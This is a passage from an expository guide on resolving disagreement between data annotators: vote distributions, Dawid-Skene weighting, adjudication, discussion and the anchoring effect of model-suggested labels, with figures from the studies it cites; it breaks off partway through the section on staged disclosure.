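A team can also keep the distribution of the annotators' votes as the label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) did this for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, and called the result CIFAR-10H. Each worker sorted 200 pictures into the ten categories, and the categories' positions on the screen varied between workers. Roughly every twentieth picture was an obvious one, to check that the worker was paying attention. The 2,571 workers gave 511,400 usable judgements, about 51 per picture.

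The votes make it possible to score a model's confidence as well as its answer. The usual measure is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = − sum over all labels of (share of votes × log of the model's probability)

A lower cross-entropy is better. Suppose 60% of workers call a blurred picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. A model that gives cat 0.6 and dog 0.4 has a cross-entropy of 0.67, using natural logarithms. One that gives cat 0.99 and dog 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 1.85. Both would be marked correct against the single label "cat", although the second gives a probability of only 0.01 to the answer that 40% of workers chose. Peterson and colleagues also measured how often a model's second choice matched the workers' second choice, which is easier to interpret.

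Models can also be trained on the votes. Peterson and colleagues found that models trained this way were 1 percentage point more accurate on other CIFAR-10 pictures than the same models trained on single labels, and 2 points more accurate on a set of less similar pictures. They were also less confident when they were wrong. But a test set can't be used to test models that were trained on its votes, so the researchers had to test these models on CIFAR-10's original training pictures.

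At $1.50 per worker, the votes cost about $3,900, or 39 cents per picture. Many of these votes added little information. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gave more than 80% of the pictures an uncertainty score below 0.1, which means that the original label summarises their votes well.

Collecting fewer votes would be cheaper but can miss a minority answer. If 20% of people would choose a second label, the probability that none of five annotators chooses it is 0.8^5, or 33%. With 50 annotators, that probability is almost zero, and the estimated share would typically be within 6 percentage points of the true share. A sensible compromise is to collect a few votes on every item and more on items where those votes differ, although some disputed items will look unanimous at first.

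Even a precise distribution of labels does not show why annotators disagreed. Some may have made mistakes, and it takes a second round of judgements to distinguish mistakes from real differences of opinion. Others may have thought two answers were reasonable but had to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with asking annotators to select every reasonable answer.

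Suppose 100 people must answer yes or no to whether a comment is toxic, and 40 say yes and 60 say no. Each person might think that only their own answer is reasonable. Or 20 might accept only yes, 20 only no, and 60 both, with those 60 choosing no two times out of three. The votes are the same, but 40 people find yes reasonable in the first case and 80 do in the second. Asking people to select every reasonable answer would reveal the difference. So would adding a third option, as long as the instructions define it as "both are reasonable".

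Allowing for more than one reasonable rating can change which system looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments by comparing their ratings with people's. The usual methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for comments with more than one reasonable rating.

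## Resolving disagreement between annotators

Annotators can disagree about an item even when it has one right answer. The team can then count votes, ask another person, have the annotators discuss the item, or drop it. All of these work reasonably well when annotators make occasional, unrelated mistakes. The choice matters more when several make the same mistake, or when one has noticed something the others missed.

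### Majority vote

A majority vote takes little effort, and no single annotator can dominate it. It suits large sets of fairly easy items. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right on 97.2% of yes/no items.

On harder items, voting can make the labels worse. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%. Voting also ignores annotators' reasons, so one who spots a detail that settles the question can be outvoted by two who overlooked it.

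### Weighting votes by accuracy

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for giving more accurate annotators more influence without knowing the correct labels. It alternates between estimating the labels from the annotators' accuracy and estimating the accuracy from the labels, until both estimates stop changing.

Suppose annotators A, B and C answer the same 100 yes/no items. All three agree on 47 items. A disagrees with the other two on 11, B on 21 and C on 21. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that yes and no are equally common and that each annotator is equally accurate on both.

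1. Take the majority answer as correct for now. A matches it on 89 items, and B and C on 79 each, so their estimated accuracies are 89%, 79% and 79%.
2. Use these accuracies to reconsider each item. Where A is alone, either A is right and both others are wrong (0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039), or A is wrong and both others are right (0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069). The probability that A is right is 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069), or 36%. Do the same for the other items.
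3. Estimate the accuracies again, using these probabilities as partial credit. A now gets credit for 36% of each of the 11 items, or about four items instead of none.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

| Pass | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and of C | Probability that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
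| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The final label matches A's answer on every item. If the estimates are correct, 95% of these labels are right, compared with 89% under a majority vote. The evidence for A's accuracy is that A agrees with B and with C on 68 items each, while B and C agree with each other on only 58, as one would expect if both often make mistakes of their own.

The full method also estimates how common each label is and keeps a table for each annotator, showing how often they give each label when another is correct, so it can account for someone who says yes too readily. Beyer and colleagues used a method like this to combine the annotators' answers for ReaL.

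The method fails when annotators' mistakes are not independent. If B and C misunderstand the same rule, they agree with each other more often, so the method gives their answers more weight. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, warn that if most workers are wrong on the hard items, such methods will probably produce the wrong answers. The method also needs many answers from each annotator, since an accuracy estimated from five items depends mostly on chance. And it treats an annotator who consistently prefers a defensible minority reading as inaccurate.

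### A third annotator

Many teams have two people label every item and call in a third only when the first two disagree. Suppose each annotator is right 90% of the time on yes/no items and they make their mistakes independently.

| First two annotators | Share of items | Final label right | Final label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and are right | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 81% | 0% |
| Agree and are wrong | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 0% | 1% |
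| Disagree | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% | 16.2% | 1.8% |
| All items | 100% | 97.2% | 2.8% |

This gives the same result as a majority vote of three but takes an average of 2.18 judgements per item instead of 3. The team could use the saving to get a better adjudicator. Even one who never made a mistake would raise accuracy only to 99%, because the first two annotators agree on a wrong answer for 1% of items, and those items never reach the adjudicator.

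That 1% grows quickly if annotators share mistakes, for instance because both saw the same misleading suggestion. Suppose 5% of the items mislead everybody, and annotators make independent mistakes on the rest but are still right 90% of the time overall. The first two annotators then agree on a wrong answer for 5.3% of the items. They disagree on only 9.5%, so their agreement looks better than before, but even a perfect adjudicator could raise accuracy only to 94.7%.

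Breast screening offers a large real-world example in which cancers that appear later reveal some of the mistakes. In Norway, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a discussion follows if either sees anything suspicious. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) reports on 487,118 women followed for two years. Doctors diagnosed 911 cancers between screenings. For 735 of these (81%), neither radiologist had seen anything suspicious, so no discussion took place. A better discussion could not have caught any of the 735, though they are not all reading errors, because many were probably too small to see at the time or had not yet developed.

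The remedy is to send the adjudicator some items on which the first two annotators agree. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) did this for eye screening in Thailand. Its adjudicators received the images on which a human grader and an algorithm disagreed, if at least one of them had graded the disease as moderate or worse. They also received random samples of images on which the two agreed, 75 with moderate or worse disease and 1,175 without. Two retina specialists graded each image independently, up to three times if they kept disagreeing, and a separate senior specialist resolved any remaining disagreements.

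### What the adjudicator should see

An adjudicator who sees only the item gives a third independent opinion. Showing the two conflicting answers saves time when there are many possible labels, but makes the adjudicator more likely to choose one of them when both are wrong. The annotators' reasons are usually worth showing, because the adjudicator can check them against the item. Names are best left out because the adjudicator may side with the more senior annotator.

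If the adjudicator can see the original label, as TACRED's third annotator could, that label acts as an extra vote, and nobody can measure its influence afterwards. It is better to hide the original label during adjudication and then apply a fixed rule for how much evidence is needed to change it.

That rule should depend on how reliable the original labels are in the set under review. When two equally accurate annotators disagree on a yes/no item, their answers cancel out, so the original label is as likely to be right as others in the set. Suppose an adjudicator who is right 90% of the time then contradicts the original label without having seen it.

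| Original labels that are right in this set | Probability that this label is right after the adjudicator contradicts it |
|---|---|
| 95% | 68% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% |

In a random sample from a good benchmark, the original label is still more likely to be right than the adjudicator, so changing it should require more evidence than the adjudicator's decision alone. Among items that the team has selected as suspicious, half the labels may be wrong, as in TACRED's challenging group, and one contrary decision is enough. The threshold is the point where the original labels and the adjudicator are equally accurate. This assumes that the original and new annotators make unrelated mistakes. If both groups tend to misread the same items, the original label deserves less weight.

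The reported error rate also depends on whether doubtful cases count as errors. Northcutt and colleagues' five-worker rule counted them as errors, which raises the rate, while keeping the original label in every doubtful case lowers it. Recording these cases as unresolved avoids both distortions.

### Discussion until agreement

Discussion lets one annotator show the others what they have missed. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared discussion with voting in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 retinal images on a five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. They then discussed every image they disagreed on until all three accepted one grade.

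The discussions changed the majority grade of 113 images, 97 of them to a more severe grade. Of the 210 images that showed moderate or worse disease by the final grades, the majority vote had missed 25 (12%), and the individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%. One common difficulty was telling microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, from small haemorrhages or dust on the camera lens. During discussion, a specialist who has found a microaneurysm can point it out so that the others can look again.

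This comparison does not prove that the discussions were right, because it counted the agreed grades as correct by definition. The specialists also settled on more precise boundaries between the grades as they talked, so some changes reflect a new definition instead of a corrected mistake.

Some indirect evidence supports the agreed grades. Krause and colleagues trained models on images of increasing sharpness and measured how well each could detect disease of any severity, using the probability that a model scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one. As the images became sharper, this probability rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the agreed grades, but by less than 0.01 against the majority vote. Sharper images mainly help a model detect tiny lesions, which suggests that the specialists had identified real lesions that were missed in the majority vote. However, the team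 had also tuned its models on images that specialists had graded by discussion, which may have favoured the agreed grades.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, discussed their disagreements when relabelling text. They took 160 items from each of four datasets labelled for whether a text is consistent with its source. Two of the researchers reviewed the items for which the answer from a group of language models differed from the original label. They worked independently, in random order, and saw neither the original label nor the models' answer. They agreed on 75.7% of the 222 items they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.486. After they discussed the items they disagreed on, agreement rose to 93.2%, with a kappa of 0.851.

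Of the labels that changed during the discussions, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent". Nahum and colleagues explain that one annotator had often found a contradiction that the other had missed. Two people who have just talked until they agreed no longer give independent answers, so the higher kappa after discussion is not evidence that the labels are more reliable. The kappa from before the discussion is the one to report as a measure of reliability.

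In both studies, the labels moved mostly in one direction, probably because a single detail could prove only one of the two labels. An annotator can point to a lesion to show that an eye is diseased, or to an unsupported claim to show that a text is inconsistent, but cannot point to the absence of either. Discussion therefore favours the label that can be proved this way, which is right when one detail is enough under the guidelines, as it is under those of Nahum and colleagues. The same tendency could bias the labels if annotators must judge an overall impression, such as whether a film review is positive.

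### Truth or the more confident speaker

Testing whether discussion leads people to the truth requires items with known answers. Chen and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each of 23 difficult sentences showed that a person had lived in a place. Official guidelines determined the correct answers. For example, under the guidelines one can infer that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city.

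Workers first answered alone. The 38 workers in the discussion group then chatted one-on-one with someone who had given the opposite answer. The 12 workers in the comparison group instead read a prepared argument for the opposite answer and could change their answers. The average worker's accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points after discussion and by 6.8 points after reading the argument. Discussion should not have raised accuracy if the more confident speaker won regardless of the facts, unless the confident workers were also the accurate ones.

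The gain was even larger on a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, where twelve workers raised their average accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8% on seven questions. But these figures compare each worker with their own earlier answers. A vote among all twelve would probably have beaten the average worker too, so the advantage of discussion over voting is smaller than these gains.

Both tasks also suited discussion because each question had one right answer, and workers could test an argument against a written rule or the clue words. In the puzzle, they also earned an extra 25 cents for holding the right answer at the end. Some workers carried an answer from one discussion into the next, so agreement between several pairs was not always independent confirmation. Discussion took 225 seconds of a worker's time on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading an argument.

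Questions that ask people to estimate a number allow a more direct comparison with voting. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), the average of four groups' agreed estimates was closer to the truth than the average of 5,180 individual estimates. When people answered again without discussing the question, the error of the average fell by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the improvement. Choosing a label is different, however, because a group cannot settle on a value between two labels.

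There is also evidence that one person can dominate a discussion. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) put crowd workers into groups of three in which one disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed whether a product review was sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Afterwards, each member gave a final answer without seeing the others' and could choose "irresolvable". After some workers dropped out, 308 usable groups remained, a third of them with only two members.

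Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another. In their statistical model, the odds of agreement when all members wrote equal amounts were less than a quarter of the odds when one member wrote almost nothing. The most active member may have had the best explanation, or the others may have given in. The study also found that discussion can make answers more accurate, but agreement alone does not show that the answers have improved.

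Breast screening decisions can again be checked against later diagnoses. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* studied eight radiologists and found that adding a second reader and a discussion detected 37 more cancers than a single reader would have. The discussion dismissed only one cancer that the first reader had suspected. In Norway, discussions had dismissed 117 of the 911 cancers that doctors diagnosed before the next screening. The odds of such a cancer were 2.4 times as high when radiologists had discussed and dismissed a woman's images as when neither radiologist had found them suspicious. The original disagreement was still informative after the discussion, so a relabelling team would do well to keep the first answers alongside the agreed label.

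A team can test its discussions by mixing in items with known answers and recording each annotator's answer and confidence beforehand. The most informative items are those on which the more confident annotator is wrong. If the pair usually settles on the right answer for these items, arguments are persuading them more than confidence is. If they usually settle on the confident annotator's answer, the team would do better to vote. The average gain in accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because confident annotators are often right, so deferring to them can also raise accuracy.

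Discussions can also improve the guidelines. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), participants discuss a disputed item and then write a rule that would settle similar disputes. One discussion can help with many items, but the team has to apply the new rule to items it has already labelled, including those everyone agreed on.

### Judging explanations without having to agree

Having annotators discuss a label until they agree assumes that there is one right answer. VariErr NLI used a two-round procedure that does not make this assumption. In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote 1,933 one-sentence explanations for their labels. In the second, they judged their own and each other's explanations without being shown who had written each one, and they did not have to agree.

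In one pair, the first sentence said that "they" had made little effort to convert people in Asia to Christianity, and the second said that the Jesuit presence there had helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment and explained that "the speaker does not understand", although neither sentence mentions a speaker. All four, including the annotator who wrote it, rejected this explanation in the second round. A majority vote would also have removed the label, but along with it any label that only one annotator gave for a good reason.

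| Labels kept | Different labels across the 500 items | Average per item | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels that at least one author still supported | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels with an explanation that at least two of the other three annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa. Weber-Genzel and colleagues define errors by the judgement of the annotator who gave each label, and so count 129 of the 878 labels as errors. Using the other annotators' judgements instead would have removed 236. Removing unpopular labels raises agreement whether or not they are wrong, so the higher agreement in the last row is not a reason to prefer that rule.

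The procedure reduces the influence of confident speakers, but annotators could still give up a valid label after reading three explanations for a different one. They could also defend a mistake they recognised as their own. A control group that reviewed only its own explanations would help measure the first effect. The method is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to almost 20 minutes of work per item. The method is best suited to a small set of items on which a team expects real label variation.

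### Experts and published sources

Expert panels are usually used when ordinary annotators lack the necessary knowledge, but experts also overlook things, and a vote among them has the same weaknesses as any other vote. In the study by Krause and colleagues, three general ophthalmologists graded the same images as the retina specialists. The general ophthalmologists' majority vote missed 16% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, compared with 12% for the specialists' vote. Better-qualified voters therefore helped less than discussion did, although misses were counted against the specialists' own final decision.

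Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, compared medical experts with fact-checkers who had to find published evidence. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and divided them into sections. Medical professionals, medical students, AI researchers and the language model GPT-5 looked for factual errors.

They then sent 834 disputed sections to both kinds of adjudicator. The first annotators had disagreed on 402 of these, and only GPT-5 had reported an error in another 389. Most of the rest contained errors that the researchers had tried to insert and that nobody had found. Two adjudicators of the same kind judged some of the sections.

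| Adjudicators compared | Sections | Agreement on whether there was an error |
|---|---|---|
| Two medical experts | 114 | 81% |
| Two fact-checkers | 203 | 67% |
| A medical expert and a fact-checker | 834 | 73% |

Agreement between an expert and a fact-checker was only slightly better than chance, at 0.18 on a scale like kappa's. Two fact-checkers disagreed with each other even more often. The three rows do not cover the same sections, so the comparison is rough, but much of the disagreement seems to come from individual adjudicators rather than from a difference between clinical experience and published sources. Replacing experts with sources would not remove that disagreement.

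The choice between experts and fact-checkers still affected the benchmark. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors listed in the answer key that included the experts' decisions, and 80% of those in the key that included the fact-checkers' decisions. Leaving out adjudication would have had a far larger effect. In the sections where all the first annotators agreed, they had marked only six errors, and 2% of GPT-5's error reports matched them. In the disputed sections, the experts upheld 530 of its 592 reports. Most of these were errors that every human annotator had missed, so a third person called in only to settle the annotators' disagreements would never have seen them.

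The medical experts who adjudicated may also have been too easily persuaded. They first judged each section on their own, then read the comments of the first annotators and GPT-5. In 8% of all their judgements, they reported an error only after reading the comments. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a convincing but mistaken comment could cause such a change. Their scoring rule counted an error if the expert reported it either before or after reading the comments, so reading them could raise the error count but never lower it. To measure the influence, a team could attach false but plausible comments to correct sections and count how often experts accept them.

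Published sources are most useful for claims such as a dose, a date or a drug name, where anyone can repeat the check. Experts are better at judging whether advice is too cautious or not urgent enough. In either case, a second adjudicator can repeat a sample of the decisions to show how much the answer key depends on who made them.

### Discarding the item

The simplest way to deal with disagreement is to remove the item. If two annotators are each right 90% of the time, keeping only the items they agree on leaves 82% of the benchmark, and 98.8% of the remaining labels (0.81 / 0.82) are right. That is better than the 97.2% with a third annotator, and it costs less.

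Removing examples on which annotators disagree can be worthwhile for training data, because the model can learn the same thing from other examples. *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling* reports that a model for recognising the sentiment of tweets improved when the researchers removed tweets on which workers disagreed, but not when they collected more labels for those tweets.

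Discarding disputed items changes what a benchmark score measures. Suppose annotators disagree on 18% of the items, and a model is right on 70% of those and 95% of the rest. Its score on the full benchmark is 0.82 × 95% + 0.18 × 70%, or 90.5%. Without the disputed items it is 95%, although the model is no better. Models that are better than others at difficult items lose their advantage.

Removal is the right choice when an item has no answer. If an item has one answer but the annotators could not establish it, the team can leave the item out of the main score and publish it in a separate list with the annotators' labels and reasons. Someone with better evidence can settle the answer later, and readers can see how much the scores depend on leaving the item out.

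## How far suggested labels pull annotators' answers

If annotators agree on a wrong label because they saw the same suggestion, neither a third annotator nor a discussion will catch the error. Researchers can measure the influence of suggestions by having people label the same items with and without them. To find out whether that influence does harm, they also need an independent way to tell which labels are right. Few studies have both the comparison and the independent check.

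### Correcting a program's output

Many collections of grammatically analysed sentences were made by people correcting a program's output. The practice goes back to the Penn Treebank, whose creators reported in 1993 that correcting was faster than labelling from scratch and produced better, more consistent labels. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested whether the corrected labels are still biased towards the program's original labels.

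In their task, every word needs a part of speech, a head (the word it depends on) and a relation to that head. For example, in a sentence containing "you need help", a reviewer changed "help" from a verb to a noun and made it the direct object of "need".

The annotators were five students with at least two months of training. They worked on 360 sentences, or 6,979 words, from essays by learners of English. Four of the five handled each sentence and produced three answer keys:

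- For the human-based key, one annotator labelled the sentence from scratch and another corrected the result.
- For the Turbo key, one annotator corrected the output of a program called the Turbo parser.
- For the RBG key, one annotator corrected the output of a rival program, the RBG parser.

Annotators did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels they were correcting. They had to mark every word as approved or corrected, so they could not skip one by accident. The table gives each parser's labelled attachment score, the percentage of words whose head and relation both match the key.

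| Parser | Human-based key | Turbo key | RBG key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.29 | 89.16 | 84.42 |
| RBG | 82.05 | 84.86 | 87.87 |

The two parsers scored the same on the human-based key, but each scored about 4 points higher than the other on the key made from its own output. A benchmark built by correcting one parser's output would therefore have made that parser look clearly better. Each parser also scored about 2.5 points higher on the key made from the other's output than on the human-based key, because the two parsers shared some answers that people working from scratch did not give.

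The parsers may have been right where the human-based key was wrong, so higher scores do not prove that the corrected keys were worse. The fifth annotator therefore judged the places where the keys differed, without knowing which key was which. The blind judgements favoured the human-based label in 62% to 64% of its differences from the Turbo key and 57% to 61% of its differences from the RBG key.

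Judges preferred the human-based label most strongly where a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser had given, choosing it 74% to 85% of the time. Where both parsers had given the approved answer, judges were almost evenly split on parts of speech and relations, and chose the human-based head 58% of the time. The parsers may therefore have deserved some of the credit they gained from their shared answers.

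The quality comparison favours the human-based key, because two people worked on it and only one worked on each of the others. This may also explain why the result differs from the Penn Treebank's. The Treebank experiment compared corrected output with unreviewed labels made from scratch, and people make many slips when they label from scratch. In a separate test by Berzak and colleagues on 300 newspaper sentences, two annotators agreed on the head and relation of 88.3% of words. Agreement rose to 90.3% after two other people had each corrected one annotator's work.

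The Penn Treebank's annotators agreed on 92.8% of parts of speech when they worked from scratch, and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The rise may not mean that the labels were better, because annotators anchored to the same output would also agree more often. Together, the two studies suggest that a team with one annotator per sentence may do better to correct a program's output, while a team with two should have the first work from scratch.

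### Suggestions on questions of interpretation

Suggestions can change labels much more when annotators have to interpret what someone means. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from New York discussions about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators could give each excerpt any of 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus", or none.

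Five people labelled each excerpt under each condition, and nobody took part in more than one condition. A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw labels from GPT-4, a model from 2023, in one of three forms:

- a list after the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- labels already highlighted in the answer form.

The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also gave, depending on how many of the five had to choose a label for it to count.

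| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators who saw highlighted labels had the highest rate of unanimity, 38%. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the majority labels. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against those from annotators who had seen the plain list. When annotators saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 instead, that model's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

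The suggestions also changed which motives appeared common in the conversations. Without suggestions, annotators found only four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data. With GPT-4's list they found 19, so this motive went from the rarest to one of the more common.

Suggestions did not save annotators time, contrary to Schroeder and colleagues' prediction. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. The extra time may have been spent answering an additional question about whether the suggestions had helped. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident, but they failed simple tests of understanding about as often as the control group.

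The study has no independent set of correct labels, so it cannot show how much of the change made the labels worse. People who must keep 20 labels in mind will overlook some, and GPT-4's suggestions may have reminded them of labels that did fit. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either agreed with the control group. The models may have detected things that people missed, or they may have shared an interpretation of the labels that differed from people's. Either way, 0.79 is not a fair score for GPT-4, because its own answers partly influenced the labels it was scored against.

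### Suggestions on questions with known answers

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and made some wrong. Each participant saw ten tables. The researchers measured performance on the last seven, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

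The experiment varied three things at random.

Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others and accepted more wrong ones. The paper's abstract stresses this result, but these participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between participants. Having to enter a correction makes people reject fewer suggestions, right or wrong, so it does more harm when more of the suggestions are wrong.

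Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no clear difference to how people handled the next seven.

Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no clear effect on accuracy.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than any of these. About 1,200 participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions. The sceptics rejected more correct suggestions, but caught enough errors to be more accurate overall. This advantage depends on the test, in which most suggestions were wrong. If only one suggestion in twenty were wrong, the sceptics could lose more accuracy by rejecting correct suggestions than they gained by catching errors.

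How often participants caught an error also depended on what they needed to know. They caught 82% of miscopied numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. On one table the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a particular rule, and only 21% accepted it. Those who rejected it were relying on their own mistaken view, so a lack of knowledge probably explains many of the errors that look like anchoring. The experiment had no control group without suggestions, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

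### Whether experts resist

Suggestions also influence experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, two weeks later, with a model's estimate beside each image. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

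Rosbach and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each person's second estimate:

second estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × model's estimate

The model's estimate counted for almost as much as the expert's own, with a weight of 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. More experienced people relied on the model somewhat less.

The suggestions reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But they did slightly more harm than good when estimates were judged by whether they fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 second estimates, an expert moved from the correct side to the wrong side, where the model's suggestion was. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct side, again matching the suggestion.

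Nobody repeated the task without suggestions, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts. The weight of 0.44 may also be too high. Even an unaided second estimate would tend to agree somewhat with the model, because both depend on the same image.

### Why agreement can rise as labels get worse

When all annotators see the same suggestions, their mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose 20% of the suggestions are wrong and annotators always accept the correct ones. When a suggestion is wrong, each annotator independently accepts it half the time and otherwise gives the right answer.

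If 20% of the suggested labels are wrong and each annotator independently accepts a wrong suggestion half the time, two annotators both accept a wrong suggestion on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of all items. They disagree on another 10%, which go to a third annotator. If that person has seen the same suggestions, they accept the wrong one on half of these items, which brings the share of wrong final labels to 10%. A single annotator with the same suggestions would have the same error rate, so the other two don't reduce it.

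The table compares these annotators with equally accurate ones who work without suggestions on yes/no items and make unrelated mistakes.

| | Same suggestions | No suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each annotator | 90% | 90% |
| Items on which two annotators agree | 90% | 82% |
| Kappa, if yes and no are equally common | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Items on which both give the same wrong answer | 5% | 1% |
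| Labels still wrong after a third annotator | 10% | 2.8% |

A team that judged its labels by kappa would prefer the annotators who saw suggestions, although they leave more than three times as many errors as those who didn't. Even a perfect adjudicator who had not seen the suggestions could not get the error rate below 5%.

The share of labels left wrong depends heavily on how often annotators accept a wrong suggestion. If they accept 20%, close to the rate for miscopied numbers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a majority vote of three annotators leaves about 2% of the labels wrong. If they accept 70%, close to the rate for errors that required knowledge of the rules, the vote leaves almost 16% wrong, compared with 14% for a single annotator. The vote does worse here because the majority usually accepts the wrong suggestion.

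A better model makes fewer wrong suggestions, but annotators may check its suggestions less carefully as they come to trust it. Beck and colleagues found no sign that early experience changed people's behaviour, but ten tables may be too few to build trust.

### When suggestions reveal what people missed

The calculation above assumes that annotators are equally accurate with and without suggestions. But a suggestion can help annotators notice something everyone has overlooked, as many of GPT-5's error reports did in the study by Cecil and Freedman. Suggestions therefore improve the labels only if they correct more mistakes than they cause.

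In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis. The students answered, saw a model's answer with a heat map of the areas that influenced it, and could then change their answers. The researchers had chosen the images so that the model matched the original labels on 35 of the 50.

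One radiologist and two trainees also graded the images without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. After discussing their disagreements, they placed 23 of the images in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased.

| Key and images | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, all 50 images | 184 | 59 | 4.9 points |
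| Original labels, 23 doubtful images | 116 | 26 | 7.7 points |
| Original labels, 27 clear images | 68 | 33 | 2.5 points |
| New grades, 27 clear images | 61 | 40 | 1.5 points |

The suggestions corrected about three mistakes for every one they caused when answers were scored against the original labels. But the gain was largest on images that the new graders could not classify as healthy or diseased. The model had been trained on labels from the same collection, so its suggestions may have steered students towards the way those labels classified doubtful images. When answers on the clear images were scored against the new grades, the suggestions corrected only about three mistakes for every two they caused.

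The new grades are also uncertain. Before their discussion, the three graders had a kappa of only 0.18 on the full five-grade scale. Still, the study shows why a team should not measure the value of suggestions using labels like those the suggesting model was trained on.

Suggested labels can make a benchmark less fair even when they make its labels more accurate. Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes. Annotators without suggestions get 10% of the labels wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated to either model's. With suggestions from A, they get only 6% wrong, but every wrong label is one they accepted from A.

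| | Labels that are right | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 90% | 74% | 74% |
| Suggestions from A | 94% | 86% | 76.4% |

The second key has fewer errors, but under it A scores almost 10 points higher than an equally good model. A team might still prefer it for collecting training data, but a team comparing models should prefer the first key or find a way to benefit from suggestions without biasing the results towards one model.

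### Answering before seeing the suggestion

The best-studied remedy is staged disclosure, in which annotators record their own answer before they see the suggested one. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw a model's answers together with each X-ray. The other group recorded their own answers first, then saw the model's and could revise theirs.

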